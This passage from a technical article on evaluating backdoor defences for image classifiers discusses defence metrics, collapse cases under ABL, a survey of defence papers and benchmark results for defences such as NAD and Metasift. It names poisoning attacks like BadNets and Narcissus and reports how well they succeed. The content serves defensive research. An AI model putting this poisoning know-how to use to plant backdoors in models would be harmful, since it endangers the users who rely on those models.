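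DER also depends on how strong the attack was before the defence was applied. Neural Cleanse reduced the ASR of BadNets to 1.27% at a 10% poisoning ratio and to 0.62% at 0.5%, with little loss of clean accuracy at either ratio. Yet its DER was 0.96 at 10% and only 0.74 at 0.5%, because the ASR at 0.5% was just 50.06% without the defence. An average DER over several ratios therefore partly measures how well the attacks worked, so tables of DER values should also give the ASR without a defence.

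The run that ABL destroyed shows how to read a collapse. Before the defence, the model with the 1×1 patch had a clean accuracy of 88.81% and an ASR of 64.61%. With a flooding value of 1.3, clean accuracy was 10%, the ASR was 100% and robust accuracy was zero. These figures mean that the model now labels every picture "airplane", with or without a trigger. The ASR went up, so the first term of the formula is zero:

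$$\text{DER} = \frac{0 - (0.8881 - 0.1000) + 1}{2} \approx 0.11$$

Judged by ASR alone, the backdoor would seem to have survived and grown stronger. The collapse probably happened because ABL isolated mostly clean images from other classes, and unlearning them would push the network away from every label except "airplane". The 2×2 patch led to the same collapse at 1.7, but the three larger patches never did. Larger patches survive random crops more often, so the network probably learns them early enough for ABL to isolate the right images.

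DER is less reliable when a model collapses onto a class other than the target. ABL did this to the BadNets vision transformer, leaving a clean accuracy of 10%, an ASR of zero and a robust accuracy of 11.11%, which corresponds to getting exactly one of the nine remaining classes right. The model is useless, yet its DER is 0.55, slightly better than doing nothing. Wu and colleagues also define a robust improvement rate, which replaces the drop in ASR with the gain in robust accuracy. This rate is only 0.10 for the same model, so reporting both rates guards against the error.

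On GTSRB with VGG-19, ABL collapsed in 12 of 25 BadNets runs, producing a model that always outputs the target class. A defender would notice this without knowing the trigger, because clean accuracy was 0.48%. These runs should be included in the results as failures of the defence, but their ASR of 100% does not measure the attack's effectiveness.

### What defence papers test

Abad and colleagues' November 2025 survey covered 183 defence papers, mainly from nine leading security and AI conferences. CIFAR-10 was the most common dataset, and BadNets and Blended were the most common attacks. Most papers tested a defence on about three datasets, one to three types of network and one to five attacks. The newest of the five most popular attacks was SIG, which the survey dates to 2021, although Barni and colleagues published it in 2019.

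About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Only nine papers reported how stealthy their attacks were, and about 5% reported how long the defence took to run. About 48% of the papers from AI conferences and 39% of those from security conferences reported clean accuracy. If a paper reports only the ASR, readers can't tell whether the model has collapsed.

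### Defences on larger datasets

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, testing about 15 defences against BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor, whose trigger is a computed pattern that fools a clean model. The experiments covered MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, four networks, and poisoning ratios of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, as well as unpoisoned data. They ran every defence with the default settings from its official code.

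The table gives results for six of the defences at a 1% ratio, averaged over attacks and networks.

| Defence | How it works | CIFAR-100, clean accuracy / ASR | ImageNet-1K, clean accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | Picks out clean training images | 12.3% / 22.7% | 70.8% / 0.2% |
| BadExpert | Detects triggered inputs | 82.1% / 73.9% | 76.8% / 57.3% |
| Scale-Up | Detects triggered inputs | 63.2% / 62.4% | 19.6% / 84.7% |
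| NAD | Fine-tunes the model with a fine-tuned copy as its teacher | 64.5% / 33.2% | 0.1% / 50.0% |
| I-BAU | Unlearns patterns that fool the model | 40.2% / 24.6% | 2.1% / 0.9% |
| Trap and Replace | Traps the backdoor in a replaceable part of the network | 55.2% / 18.1% | 14.6% / 2.9% |

On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift kept clean accuracy high and the attack success rate near zero. The other defences either left the backdoor working or ruined the model's clean accuracy. But Metasift was among the worst on CIFAR-100, where models defended with it classified about one in eight clean images correctly. Testing it on only one of these datasets would therefore have been misleading.

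With NAD, clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K was 0.1%, which is what a model scores if it outputs the same one of the 1,000 classes every time. Such a model has an ASR of 100% if that class is the target and 0% otherwise. NAD's average ASR was 50.0%, but it was also 50.0% with no attack, and 42.9%, or three sevenths, at a 0.5% ratio. These averages are probably just the share of collapsed models that always output the target class, not evidence that the defence partly worked.

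The CIFAR-100 averages also don't cover the same attacks at every poisoning ratio. Narcissus, a clean-label attack, cannot poison more than 1% of the dataset, so the average at 5% leaves out one of the hardest attacks to defend against. This omission may explain part of the drop in NAD's average ASR from 33.2% at a 1% ratio to 20.5% at 5%, a drop that seems to support the finding that more poison is easier to remove. A fair comparison of ratios has to use the same attacks at each one.

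Compatibility clustering, AIBD and PDB did not finish within the 10-hour limit, and some ImageNet-1K runs failed after using more than 300 GB of memory. PDB had been one of the two best defences on MNIST and CIFAR-100. The successful runs alone took over 170 days of computing.

These failures show that default settings often do not carry over to larger datasets. The methods might still work there with different settings, and Abad and colleagues acknowledge that tuning would probably have improved several defences.

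### Tuning, repeated runs and clean models

Under the survey's guidelines, a fair comparison either keeps every defence at its default settings or gives every defence the same tuning effort. As with attacks, keeping the defaults takes less work but favours methods already tuned for the test dataset. Abad and colleagues therefore also recommend tuning and validating each defence on several datasets.

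A real defender, unlike an attacker, does not have the trigger and so cannot measure the ASR. A tester who uses the ASR to pick ANP's threshold is therefore tuning the defence with information a real defender would lack. BackdoorBench's 10% rule avoids this problem because it needs only clean images. Another option is to tune the defence against a few known attacks and score it on different ones.

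The guidelines also call for repeated runs, with the spread reported beside the average. Abad and colleagues ran BadNets ten times at a 0.5% poisoning ratio on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18. Clean accuracy was stable under most defences, but the ASR fluctuated strongly under more than half of the defences. This variation can come from the attack, the defence or both. If a defence repairs an already trained model, applying it several times to one saved backdoored model, and then once to each of several models backdoored in separate runs, would separate the two sources.

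Finally, defences need to be tested on models without a backdoor, since a defender usually does not know whether there is one. Most of the surveyed papers did not discuss this case. The clean CIFAR-100 models averaged 79.9% accuracy before any defence. The average fell to 71.6% with PDB, 68.3% with NAD, 39.6% with I-BAU and 3.6% with AIBD.
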